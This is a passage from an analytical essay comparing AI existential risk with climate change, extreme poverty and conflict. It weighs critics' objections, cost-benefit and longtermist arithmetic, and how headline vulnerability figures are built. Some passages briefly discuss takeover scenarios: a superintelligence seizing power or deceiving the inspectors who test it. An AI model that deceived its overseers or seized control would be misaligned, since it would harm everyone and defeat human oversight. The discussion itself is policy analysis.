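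The importance of having a known remedy depends on what prevents its use. If a clinic can't afford bed nets, a donor can pay for them. Donors can also pay for tents and food for people who flee a war, but they can't buy an end to most wars, because a lack of money isn't what keeps the fighting going. Climate change is somewhere in between, since solar panels and sea walls need money while laws against burning coal need votes. The argument therefore supports spending on health and poverty more strongly than it supports a general preference for climate, poverty and conflict over AI.

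The danger from superintelligence also has an easily understood remedy, which is not to build it. Lazar and colleagues wrote that the future of AI may be more "within our collective control" than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, the climate journalist Westervelt (2026) complains that supposedly sensible people keep calling nuclear war, climate change and now an AI takeover inevitable, although different choices would avoid all of them. If Westervelt is right, it is hard to argue that only climate change has a known solution. In both cases people know what would work, but powerful companies and governments have reasons not to do it.

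Critics also believe that AI safety gets more than its share of funding. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to alignment research. Divided among the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, that is about 42 cents each, so moving all of it would barely change world poverty. But at the $100 per year of life that Karnofsky once quoted for a malaria charity, it would buy more than 3 million years of life, if the charity could spend that much equally well. Critics can therefore reasonably object to the spending, though it is far too small to explain why malaria or poverty persists.

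Lazar and colleagues give another reason to start with present harms. They ask why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of dealing with the AI it already has. The argument is persuasive up to a point. A regulator that has learned to inspect hiring software will have staff, legal powers and some experience of companies that hide their mistakes, which would all be useful later. But it won't have learned from this work how to test whether a system far more capable than its inspectors is deceiving them.

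Loi and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with threats to its existence. They call this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they say research is needed to establish how far longtermists neglect such risks. Their chain is also a forecast, and there is no record of it ending a civilisation. If it is right, defending human rights now would help reduce existential risk, and the two priorities would partly overlap.

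### Who owes what to whom

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker and colleagues object to the way some longtermists speak for "all humanity". They cite a 2022 *Time* article that described the typical effective altruist as a university-educated white man in his twenties living in North America or Europe. They also cite a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, most of them from the tech industry. The United States and Britain produced more than a third of the principles in these documents, and no African or South American country was represented. Two of the paper's five authors hold posts at African universities, Caesar Atuire in Ghana and Nancy Jecker in Johannesburg, although both also work in rich countries.

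Their complaint is partly about moral theory. Effective altruists count everyone's interests impartially. Many traditions outside the West begin with a person's ties to family, neighbours and community, and do not treat those ties as a means of increasing total welfare. Someone raised in such a tradition may think that a person who neglects hungry neighbours to protect people who might live in a thousand years has misunderstood morality. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), the same authors recommend starting with the power of the largest AI companies and working with the people whom AI already harms. They later published a comment in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024).

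Jecker and colleagues also argue that if AI ends humanity, the people who would have been born later are not wronged by never existing. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024) argues that bioethics should consider several generations. Even if Jecker and colleagues are right, their argument does not apply to the 8 billion people alive today. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill today's poor along with the rich, and hardly any of the poor would have had a say in building it. The missing African and South American countries are therefore also a reason to give poorer countries more power over superintelligence, not only a reason to talk about it less.

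The claim of justice is easiest to defend where one party caused another's loss. A family in Nepal that loses its house to a flood made worse by warming has done almost nothing to warm the planet, while the countries that burned most of the coal and oil grew rich partly by doing so. The moderators have a similar claim on the companies whose filters they train. When a family is poor because of a corrupt local government or a long drought, it is harder to say who owes them help. In a war, the attacker may owe the victims a great deal, while a distant donor owes them nothing in particular. Many people would still say that the rich should help in these cases, but as a duty to relieve suffering rather than to repair damage they did.

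Asking who owes what also makes the conflict with AI risk look smaller. Rich countries may owe money for climate damage, while AI companies may have a duty not to expose the public to a risk of death. These claims compete only when they fall on the same person or budget, such as the budget of a charity that has neither obligation but wants to help with both problems.

Loi and colleagues argue from rights. They fear that calculations in which any chance of extinction outweighs everything else let people dismiss the rights of anyone alive now. They prefer a view on which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. But someone who holds that view should also object when a company imposes a risk of death on people without their consent, even if the company expects its product to cure diseases. The appeal to rights is a good answer to people who would ignore the present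 for the sake of the distant future, but not to people who fear that AI will kill those now alive within a decade or two.

### Who gains from the warnings

O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" more than a warning about machines. In his account, company leaders who warn that AI could destroy humanity present themselves as the only people who know how to prevent it. Politicians then consult them about future machines instead of questioning them about present wages, pollution and surveillance. A company that may be building humanity's last invention can also ask investors to overlook ordinary measures of profit. Lazar and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2023, warning against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

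Loi and colleagues explain why warning about uncontrolled superintelligence might cost a company little. If AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it does not, profits no longer matter because everyone may be dead. By contrast, a rule on emotional manipulation of users could reduce next year's income. Jecker and colleagues treat this as an ordinary conflict of interest, like a doctor owning shares in a drug company. They cite a finding that between 2014 and 2022 authors with industry ties published 71% more on AI ethics than academics did.

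The evidence that these warnings brought the companies money or lighter regulation is weaker. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction. But in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that the talk caused the growth, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both. They also pointed out that academics and others with no stake in AI companies signed the 2023 statement. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, so readers who discount company statements for bias may want to discount this paper a little as well.

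O'Sullivan's evidence about regulation is mixed too. He says that political energy concentrates on speculative systems, but grants that the EU's AI Act regulates present harms and deals with future ones in one section. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that people were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about existential risks.

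There is better evidence that early warnings helped to inspire the companies' founders. Transformer's *Book Review* describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, first tried to build advanced AI, then decided it could be deadly and began warning others. The review describes the warnings as "intoxicating" and gives Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI, as its example. This supports the critics' suspicion that talk of superintelligence has helped to bring it closer. It also suggests that many of the people involved believed what they said, which one would not expect of a marketing campaign.

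The warnings may be true even if they are profitable. Critics can give less weight to people who profit from them and consult people who don't. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives softened their language for the press while admitting fear in private. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) reports that some people called it a stunt anyway. If Coxon's account is accurate, the companies have been understating their fear in public, not exaggerating it. But it is one person's account of private conversations, and outsiders can't easily check it.

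The warnings have also become less convenient for the companies since Loi and colleagues wrote in 2025, because some of the people giving these warnings now want to ban superintelligence.

The critics are most convincing on who should be in charge. Someone who believes the warnings has even more reason than O'Sullivan to distrust companies that race to build what they say could kill everyone. O'Sullivan recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, Altman returned and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that the company's mission was really about profit, but it should worry people who fear superintelligence just as much, because the board had the formal power to restrain the company's leader and could not use it. His proposals include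 making developers show that a system is safe before they release it, and international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who put AI risk first are asking for the same measures.

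## The case for putting AI risk first

There are two arguments for putting AI risk ahead of climate change, poverty and war, and people often treat them as one. The present-people argument counts only people alive now. An uncontrolled superintelligence could kill so many of them that even a small chance of this happening might outweigh large and certain losses. The future-generations argument also counts everyone who might live later if humanity survives. Far more lives are then at stake, and most of the philosophical objections are to this argument. Someone can reject it completely and still accept the present-people argument.

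### Counting only people alive today

With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within ten years comes to 8.2 million expected deaths a year, and a 0.1% chance to 820,000. Researchers disagree widely about the true probability, but the calculation also works backwards, from a known harm to the chance of extinction that would match it:

break-even probability = (deaths per year × number of years) ÷ people alive

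A harm that kills 1 million people a year kills 10 million in a decade, or 0.12% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Judged by deaths alone, it is as bad as a 0.12% chance of extinction over the same decade. The 96,893 climate deaths a year that Prideaux cites are equivalent to a 0.012% chance. Disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, or about 62 million a year, which is equivalent to a 7.6% chance. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger that the chance of extinction is above 10% must therefore think that AI accounts for more expected deaths over the next decade than all other causes together.

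Counting deaths is a crude measure, partly because people die at different ages. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) put the average age of people alive at 38 and life expectancy at 70.5, so the average person would lose about 32.5 years to extinction. Malaria mostly kills young children, who lose far more years. If the million people who die each year would otherwise have lived another 65 years, the break-even probability doubles to about 0.24%.

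Counting suffering short of death can raise the break-even probability much further. If extreme poverty takes away a billion healthy years of life annually, as 80,000 Hours roughly assumes, it takes away 10 billion over ten years. People now alive have about 267 billion years left in total, so the break-even probability is 3.8%, and a 1% risk from AI would be the smaller problem. On the AI side, counting only deaths omits the harm from a loss of control that left everyone alive but powerless, however badly they lived afterwards.

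The calculation also ignores how much of each harm anyone can prevent, and a 1% risk that nobody can reduce is no reason to spend money. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century and supposed that spending $1 billion every year would lower it by a hundredth, to 0.99%. Each year of life saved would then cost between $1,500 and $26,000, averaging $9,200. That is good value by the standards of health services in rich countries, but poor compared with the roughly $100 that Karnofsky once quoted for a malaria charity. If the risk were 10% in a decade and the money still removed a hundredth of it, the average cost would fall to about $92. A donor who counts only living people and accepts Lewis's guess about what money achieves would therefore need to believe something close to Hubinger's figure before choosing AI safety over malaria.

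Governments can justify spending on AI risk more easily, because they already pay far more to save a life than a malaria charity does. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, one from an engineered pandemic at 3%, and a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

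They then propose a ten-year programme against all three dangers that would cost the United States less than $400 billion, and judge that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. This would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive. The programme passes a cost-benefit test even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight.

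The weak point is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by calling it a low bar. It is also easier to pass a government's cost-benefit test than to save lives as cheaply as malaria nets do. If a disaster would kill 5 billion people, cutting its risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. On Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of half a percentage point, the cost per life is $16,000, still several times the $4,000 or $5,000 for which nets can save one. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the programme's cost, so they could be much better value than the programme as a whole.

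Counting only living people can be a reason to build superintelligence quickly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone alive will die of something and a safe superintelligence might prevent that. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and survivors would gain a lifespan of 800 years. A launch with a 95% chance of killing everyone would offer the same expected years of life as never launching, because 5% of 800 is 40. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, notes that Bostrom's models sometimes favour an immediate launch at a risk as high as 95%.

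Few people would take that gamble for themselves, let alone impose it on their neighbours. Many also want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out. Even someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning has grounds to fund AI safety. If survivors would live 800 years, cutting the danger by one percentage point gains each person eight expected years, compared with less than half a year if they would live only 40. Bostrom disagrees with others who worry about AI mainly about how long to wait. In many of the cases he models, he favours moving quickly towards very capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

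### A war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. With today's population, 82 million people would survive the less deadly war. Killing them too would raise the death toll by only about 1%. But Parfit thought that extinction would be many times worse, because survivors could rebuild over the following centuries and have descendants for millions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad lists what else would end with the last people: every culture and family, all art and science, and projects that earlier generations left for later ones to finish.

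Most people do not at first share Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% agreed with it. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to suppose that life would become much better. Longtermists can say that people come to agree once they think about the future, though a sceptic can answer that the researchers told them which part of the future to think about.

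If Parfit is right, it matters whether survivors of a disaster could repopulate the planet, as well as how many people die. An Oman Observer column, *Will we survive the next 100 years* (2024), describes runaway warming that makes most of the Earth too hot to live in but leaves Antarctica and the far north habitable. Billions could die, but the survivors' descendants could still repopulate the planet. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) likewise thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. A misaligned superintelligence might leave no such refuge, because it could reshape the environment everywhere, regardless of whether humans survived. The future-generations argument therefore favours work on AI over work on climate or nuclear war more strongly than expected deaths alone would.

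Bostrom, one of Parfit's successors, argued in 2013 that Earth could support 10 million billion future lives even if nobody ever left it. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then be worth 100 million lives. Ord gave existential risk a similar priority in his book *The Precipice* (2020), but for a broader set of reasons. He put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. According to *ethics of existential risk*, he appealed to the future, the present, the past, humanity's virtues as a civilisation and its possible significance in the universe. Readers who doubt that unborn people count can still accept several of these reasons.

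In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, and they compare AI safety directly with malaria nets. They assume a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, which they consider very cautious. They also suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut that chance by 1%, which is a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in absolute terms.

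Greaves and MacAskill's most restrictive estimate of the future is 100 trillion lives, or about 10 billion a century for a million years, with no space settlement and no conscious AI. By their figures, spending $1 billion on reducing AI risk saves one hundred-thousandth of those lives. That is a billion lives, or 100 for every $100. The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. Their preferred estimate allows for space settlement and conscious AI, and on that estimate $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

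### People who never exist

On person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. A couple who decide not to have a child, for example, have not wronged that child. On this view, extinction is a disaster for the 8.2 billion people it kills, but the absence of later generations does not make it worse, so Parfit's two wars are almost equally bad. Cold Takes' *debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* compares three ways of counting the lives saved by preventing extinction. The count could be 8 billion, 80 billion if it includes the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion, an estimate of everyone who could ever be born. A strict person-affecting view allows only the 8 billion figure.

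Greaves and MacAskill concede that the far-future case for preventing extinction may depend on disputed views about population. They argue that AI is different because a superintelligence that seized power might run a vast civilisation. If its inhabitants were conscious, or if a dictator used AI to rule human beings permanently, a large population would exist whether or not the takeover was prevented. Work on AI safety would then improve lives instead of creating them. This argument requires either that the AI systems can suffer or that humans survive. It also fails to persuade people who refuse to compare futures with different inhabitants, a position Greaves and MacAskill find implausible.

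Person-affecting views also differ over who counts. Some include only people alive now, while others include anyone who will exist whatever we do. On the broader view, a bomb set to go off in a thousand years still wrongs the people it kills. The narrower view is a problem for anyone who wants to put climate change first, because many of the people warming will harm late this century have not been born. Lewis adds that most people should be unsure about such an obscure question. If they are, the possible loss of future generations should count for something, though philosophers have not agreed on how to decide how much.

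### Thorstad's objection to the arithmetic

Thorstad grants that future lives matter as much as present ones but argues that longtermists have miscounted them. Suppose humanity has a 20% risk of extinction in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 80%, the chance of surviving the next as well is 64%, and so on, and the whole series adds up to four expected centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would change the sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which is five. The most our generation could achieve would therefore be one extra expected century, because later risks would remain.

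More generally, if a century of human life has value *v* and the risk in each century is *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fv*, whatever the risk was to begin with, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. A higher risk in every century also shortens the expected future, so on this model, arguing that humanity is in great danger does not strengthen the longtermist case, although people who argue this usually think it does.

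Thorstad (2023) applies this criticism to Bostrom's claim in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Bostrom's tiny reduction therefore requires risk to stay extremely low for millions of centuries, which no present generation can arrange.

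Population forecasts reduce the numbers further. Longtermists often ask how many people a planet could support, while demographers ask how many children people are likely to have. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

All this can change the comparison with malaria nets. The figures below use Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that spending $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, and change only the number of lives at stake.

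| Lives at stake | Lives saved by $100 of AI safety |
|---|---|
| Only the 8.2 billion people now alive | 0.008 |
| 20 to 30 billion future people | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| 10 billion people a century, with a 20% risk of extinction each century | 0.05 |
| 10 billion people a century, with a 1% risk each century | 1 |
| 10 billion people a century for a million years | 100 |

Spending $100 on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives, which is three times as many as AI safety saves in the top row but 4,000 times fewer than in the bottom row. Thorstad's corrections remove most and sometimes all of AI safety's lead in the bottom row. The top row depends on a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe. If the chance is 1% and the money still prevents one catastrophe in a hundred, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.08 lives, more than malaria nets save, even without counting future people.

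Longtermists who think the present risk is high can answer that it will not stay high. They believe that humanity is passing through a dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, and will be much safer if it gets through. By Thorstad's own calculations, if the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. It would be worth only a tenth of a century if the risk never fell, and less than half a century if the danger lasted for 20 centuries. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who has the same chance every day for a year. Spending heavily on protection makes more sense for the first person, because the second will almost certainly die anyway.

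Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a sharp fall in risk, because new technology created most of the present danger and later technology could be more destructive still. He doubts that humanity would be thousands of times safer even if it became wiser or more united. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the threats from AI and engineered viruses come from technology.

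In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the most important reason for putting AI risk first: the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, perhaps by placing civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. If a well-aligned superintelligence could do that, getting through its development safely would be worth far more than surviving one risky century among many. But this is a bold forecast about a machine nobody has built, and a single power strong enough to abolish all other risks would itself be dangerous if it had the wrong aims.

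Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, rejects Thorstad's conclusion and starts from a possible future of 10<sup>52</sup> lives. With a future that large, a longtermist does not need to be confident that the danger will pass. A 1% chance of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% a century is enough alone to make a one-tenth cut in this century's risk worth 1.6 centuries, sixteen times what it is worth if the danger never falls. Thorstad's criticism is therefore strongest against people who expect an immense future. It is weaker against those who rely on a small chance of one, although they must then defend basing decisions on small chances.

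### Discounting future welfare

Longtermism would also fail if welfare mattered less simply because it came later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life in 1,000 years counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today. If 100 million people were born every year forever, their lives would together count for only about 10 billion lives today, not much more than the present population. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind defeats their argument.

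They reply that when someone lives is no reason to care less about them. A child poisoned by leaking nuclear waste in 200 years would suffer just as much as a child poisoned today. There are good reasons to discount money, because it can earn interest and future people may be richer, and to allow for the chance that future people never exist. None of these reasons makes their pain less important. Greaves and MacAskill report that almost all moral philosophers agree, but economists are more divided. In a survey of economists who specialise in discounting, 38% endorsed giving welfare equal weight regardless of when it occurs.

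The present-people argument hardly depends on this dispute over discount rates, since the deaths it counts could happen within a decade. Shulman and Thornley used a discount rate of 7%, the highest that the US government's guidance recommends, and their programme still passed a cost-benefit test.

### Conclusions that depend on future generations

A government that rejected longtermism would still have good reason to fund AI safety if it accepted anything like Ord's estimates. Shulman and Thornley think such a government would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because protecting people alive today is enough to justify the best measures, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. For example, if the risk is 1% and each of two safeguards would halve it, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

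The longtermist government would go further. It would build refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and restart civilisation, though these would save very few of the people now alive. It would move money from nuclear war towards AI, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. It might also cut pensions and medical care to fund very small reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley believe voters would never tolerate this, and advise longtermists to ask governments only for what present citizens are willing to pay for. An average of $5 a year from each American would pay for extensive refuges.

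Whether to delay superintelligence depends most on how much future generations count. Suppose, as Bostrom does, that a safe superintelligence could prevent most deaths. Each year of delay would then mean up to 62 million preventable deaths, or about 0.76% of everyone alive. Someone who counts only people alive today should accept a year's pause if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. Counting 100 trillion future lives as well reduces that threshold to less than one in a million.

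## What the figures of 3.6 billion, 1 billion and 2 billion count

None of the three headline figures counts deaths, so on their own they cannot show how these problems compare with AI risk by expected deaths. The climate and conflict figures count everyone who lives in certain countries, including people who have not been affected by any flood or battle. The poverty figure counts people who are badly off, but it is about 200 million too high or too low, depending on the definition of poverty.

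### 3.6 billion people vulnerable to climate change

The IPCC reached its range of 3.3 to 3.6 billion by placing each country in one of five tiers of vulnerability and adding up the entire populations of countries in the two most vulnerable tiers, according to Climate Home News' *Mapping vulnerability*. Mozambique, Somalia, Nigeria, Afghanistan and Haiti are in the most vulnerable tier, and India, Pakistan and the Philippines are in the next one down. India has more than 1.4 billion inhabitants, so moving it down a tier would cut the total by about two-fifths.

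The IPCC based the tiers on indicators from two existing indexes, the INFORM Risk Index and the WorldRiskIndex. The indicators cover extreme poverty, inequality, health care, basic infrastructure, literacy, governance and perceived corruption. The classification leaves out exposure to storms, floods, heat and rising seas, because scientists do not agree on how to compare the severity of different hazards. It also leaves out future warming. The IPCC defines vulnerability as "the propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected", so a country with mild weather can still be vulnerable.

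Some of the results look odd. Caribbean islands that face hurricanes and rising seas rank as less vulnerable than much of Africa because they have more money and better infrastructure. Australia ranks among the safest places, although floods had just killed 20 people there when Climate Home News described the ranking. The IPCC slide set *Key Findings of the AR6 Report on Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability* lists the Arctic among the "hotspots of high vulnerability" where the 3.3 to 3.6 billion live. But Canada and Sweden are in the least vulnerable tier, so a total that counts whole countries leaves out the people in their Arctic regions.

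Many governments objected to the map behind the number. The IPCC's summary for policymakers left out the map, though a version is in the full report. Some governments said that national averages hide differences within countries, and others thought that judging countries on governance and corruption favoured rich ones. Climate finance may depend on such judgements, because rich countries have promised it to "particularly vulnerable" developing countries without agreeing how to measure vulnerability.

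Jörn Birkmann, one of the report's coordinating lead authors, told Climate Home News that he and his colleagues were not calling everyone in Chad or Afghanistan vulnerable. He accepted that rich countries have vulnerable groups too, but said that Germany or the United States can afford to protect them, unlike Somalia. Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute was less sure that rich governments will use their money well, and would rather know what makes particular people vulnerable. His complaint matters for anyone who cites the 3.6 billion as a count of sufferers, because the figure includes a surgeon in Mumbai but excludes a pensioner whose house in Queensland has flooded.

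The World Bank now publishes something closer to what Klein wanted. Its economists combine maps of hazards with household surveys and count people who are both in harm's way and badly placed to recover. Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Fifth of the World’s Population at High Risk from Climate-Related Hazards*, describe the method. A place counts as exposed if it has at least a 1% chance each year of any of the following:

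- a flood deeper than half a metre
- a cyclone of category 2 or above
- five days of heat and humidity near the limit at which a healthy person at rest can keep a normal body temperature

Rural areas also count if severe drought has struck more than 30% of their farmland at least once in 39 years of records. A 1% annual chance becomes a 52% chance over an average life of 72 years (1 − 0.99<sup>72</sup>).

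*Exposure, Vulnerability, and Adaptation to Climate Hazards* (Benschop, Lønborg and Groves, 2026) reports that 4.5 billion people were exposed to climate hazards in 2024, 2.8 billion were highly vulnerable and 1.5 billion were both. People count as highly vulnerable if they fall short on any one of seven measures: income, schooling, access to a bank or mobile-money account, social protection, safe drinking water, electricity, and access to services and markets. The World Bank's *Who is at high risk from climate hazards?* (October 2026) gives the same figure of 1.5 billion. About 1.2 billion of these people live in countries with data, and the rest are an extrapolation.

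This count is less than half the IPCC's and gives much more detail about the people in it, but it depends on the cutoffs the economists chose. Someone whose only disadvantage is having no bank account counts as highly vulnerable. In Hill and colleagues' data for 2021, 19% of the world's population was at high risk. If the count required at least two disadvantages, the share would fall to 8%, or about 630 million people. The count also does not measure the effect of global warming, because floods and cyclones happened before the planet warmed and the count does not separate out the ones that warming made worse.

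According to the World Bank's *Who is most at risk?*, the share of people at high risk fell from one in three in 2010 to one in five, while the number exposed to hazards rose by 461 million. The share fell because fewer of the people exposed would struggle to recover from a disaster.

### 1 billion people in extreme poverty

The World Bank sets its $3.00 line in 2021 prices and adjusts it for the cost of living, so the line represents what $3 would have bought in the United States in 2021. World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, about a tenth of humanity, were below this line in 2024, the latest year with enough survey data. The figure of 811 million for 2026 is a projection.

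The World Bank also revises its estimates for past years. In March 2026 it put the number of people in poverty in 2024 at 847 million, and by September it had lowered that estimate by 22.5 million. The revision reflects changes in the data, mainly a new survey in South Asia that replaced an extrapolation, rather than a fall in poverty.

UNDP assesses households in 108 developing countries on the ten indicators of its multidimensional index. Two indicators cover health and two cover education, each weighted one-sixth. The other six cover living standards, such as electricity and sanitation, and are weighted one-eighteenth each. Everyone in a household counts as poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least one-third (UNDP, *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010*, 2026).

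A household that lacks electricity, decent sanitation, safe water and clean cooking fuel scores four-eighteenths, or 22%, so it does not count as poor. If one of its members is also undernourished, its score rises to 39% and it counts as poor. More than half of the 1.2 billion people who are poor by this test are children.

A family can be poor by one measure and not by the other. A family earning $4 a day per person may have malnourished children and no school nearby, while one on $2.50 may have a free school and a clinic in the village. "Extreme poverty" is the World Bank's term, and the headline figure of 1 billion is 23% higher than the Bank's current count.

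UNDP's count of poor people rose in 2026 for the first time since the index began in 2010, by 51.5 million. This is weaker evidence of worsening lives than it sounds, because only 13 countries had new estimates. In 95 others, 15.8 million people joined the count only because UNDP updated its population figures. In Angola and Zambia, the share of poor people fell but their number rose, because the population grew faster than poverty declined. In Nigeria, both the share and the number rose.

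The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* puts extreme poverty at 60% of the world's population in 1950 and 10% in 2025. The number of extremely poor people rose from about 1.5 billion in 1950 to about 2.3 billion in 1990, then fell by nearly two-thirds, mostly because of China and India. China had a billion extremely poor people in 1990 and almost none by 2015.

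That progress has stopped. The World Bank's latest poverty report finds the rate unchanged since 2019, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian news summary. If poverty had kept falling at the pace of 2000 to 2013, another 243 million people would have escaped it. On current trends, the World Bank expects little progress before 2030 and probably more extreme poverty by 2050. The last ten years give much less support to the view that poverty is solving itself, whose proponents tend to start their graphs in 1990.

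A headcount also does not show how poor people are. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* estimates that the average person in extreme poverty consumes about $1.95 a day, up from $1.80 in 1990. Over the same period, the world average rose from $13 to $22. Someone who goes from $2.90 a day to $3.10 leaves the count though their life barely changes, and someone who falls from $2 to $1 does not affect the count. Crónica Viva reports that most people who left extreme poverty since 2000 still live on less than $8.30 a day and could fall back into it in a crisis.

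### 2 billion people affected by conflict

The conflict figure has changed its meaning as people repeated it. The United Nations' *Peacebuilding and sustaining peace* (2022), a report by Secretary-General Guterres dated 28 January 2022, says that approximately 2 billion people "live in conflict-affected countries", but it does not define "conflict-affected", list the countries or give a source for the number. Two months later, in the speech printed in the United Nations' *‘War’s Greatest Cost Is Its Human Toll’, Secretary-General Reminds Peacebuilding Commission*, Guterres spoke of "conflict-affected areas". The headline of TRT World's *UN*, an Associated Press story about the speech, put the 2 billion in "conflict zones".

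The written report is the better guide, and it counts the residents of whole countries, which makes a great difference in large ones. Nigeria, for example, has a long-running insurgency in its north-east, more than a thousand kilometres from Lagos. If Nigeria is on the UN's unpublished list, the UN's figure includes everyone in Lagos.

The UN report's other numbers are much smaller. It counts 84 million people who had fled their homes because of persecution, conflict, violence or human rights violations, equal to about 4% of the 2 billion. It also forecast that 274 million people would need humanitarian aid in 2022, though some of them because of droughts or other disasters.

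Estimates based on distance from the fighting fall between these. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts people living within five kilometres of a violent event. It estimates that about one person in eight, or roughly a billion people, was exposed to conflict in 2024. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) uses a 50-kilometre radius and found that about 470 million children, nearly one in five, lived in conflict zones in 2023. Neither radius is obviously right, since a family may be unaffected by a single shooting three kilometres away but go hungry because a port 300 kilometres away is blockaded.

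War has become more common since Guterres's speech. The UN report gives a count of 56 conflicts involving a state in 2020, based on data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden. The program recorded 61 such conflicts in 2024 and nearly 160,000 deaths from organised violence that year. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, counted 123 million forcibly displaced people at the end of 2024, almost 50% more than the 84 million in the UN report.

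### Why the total is not 6.6 billion

The three groups overlap, so adding the figures counts some people three times, such as a farmer in north-eastern Nigeria who lives on $2 a day near the fighting. The number of different people could in principle be as low as 3.6 billion, if everyone who is poor or lives in a country at war also lives in a country that the IPCC calls highly vulnerable.

The true number is probably much nearer 3.6 billion than 6.6 billion. Extreme poverty is one of the indicators that put a country in the IPCC's upper tiers, so the classification guarantees some overlap. Poverty is also one of the World Bank's seven tests of vulnerability to climate hazards. UNDP's *New Global Multidimensional Poverty Index Report* (2025) found that 887 million of the 1.1 billion people then in multidimensional poverty were exposed to extreme heat, flooding, drought or air pollution. Air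 pollution is not strictly a climate hazard, so the overlap with climate hazards alone may be a little smaller.

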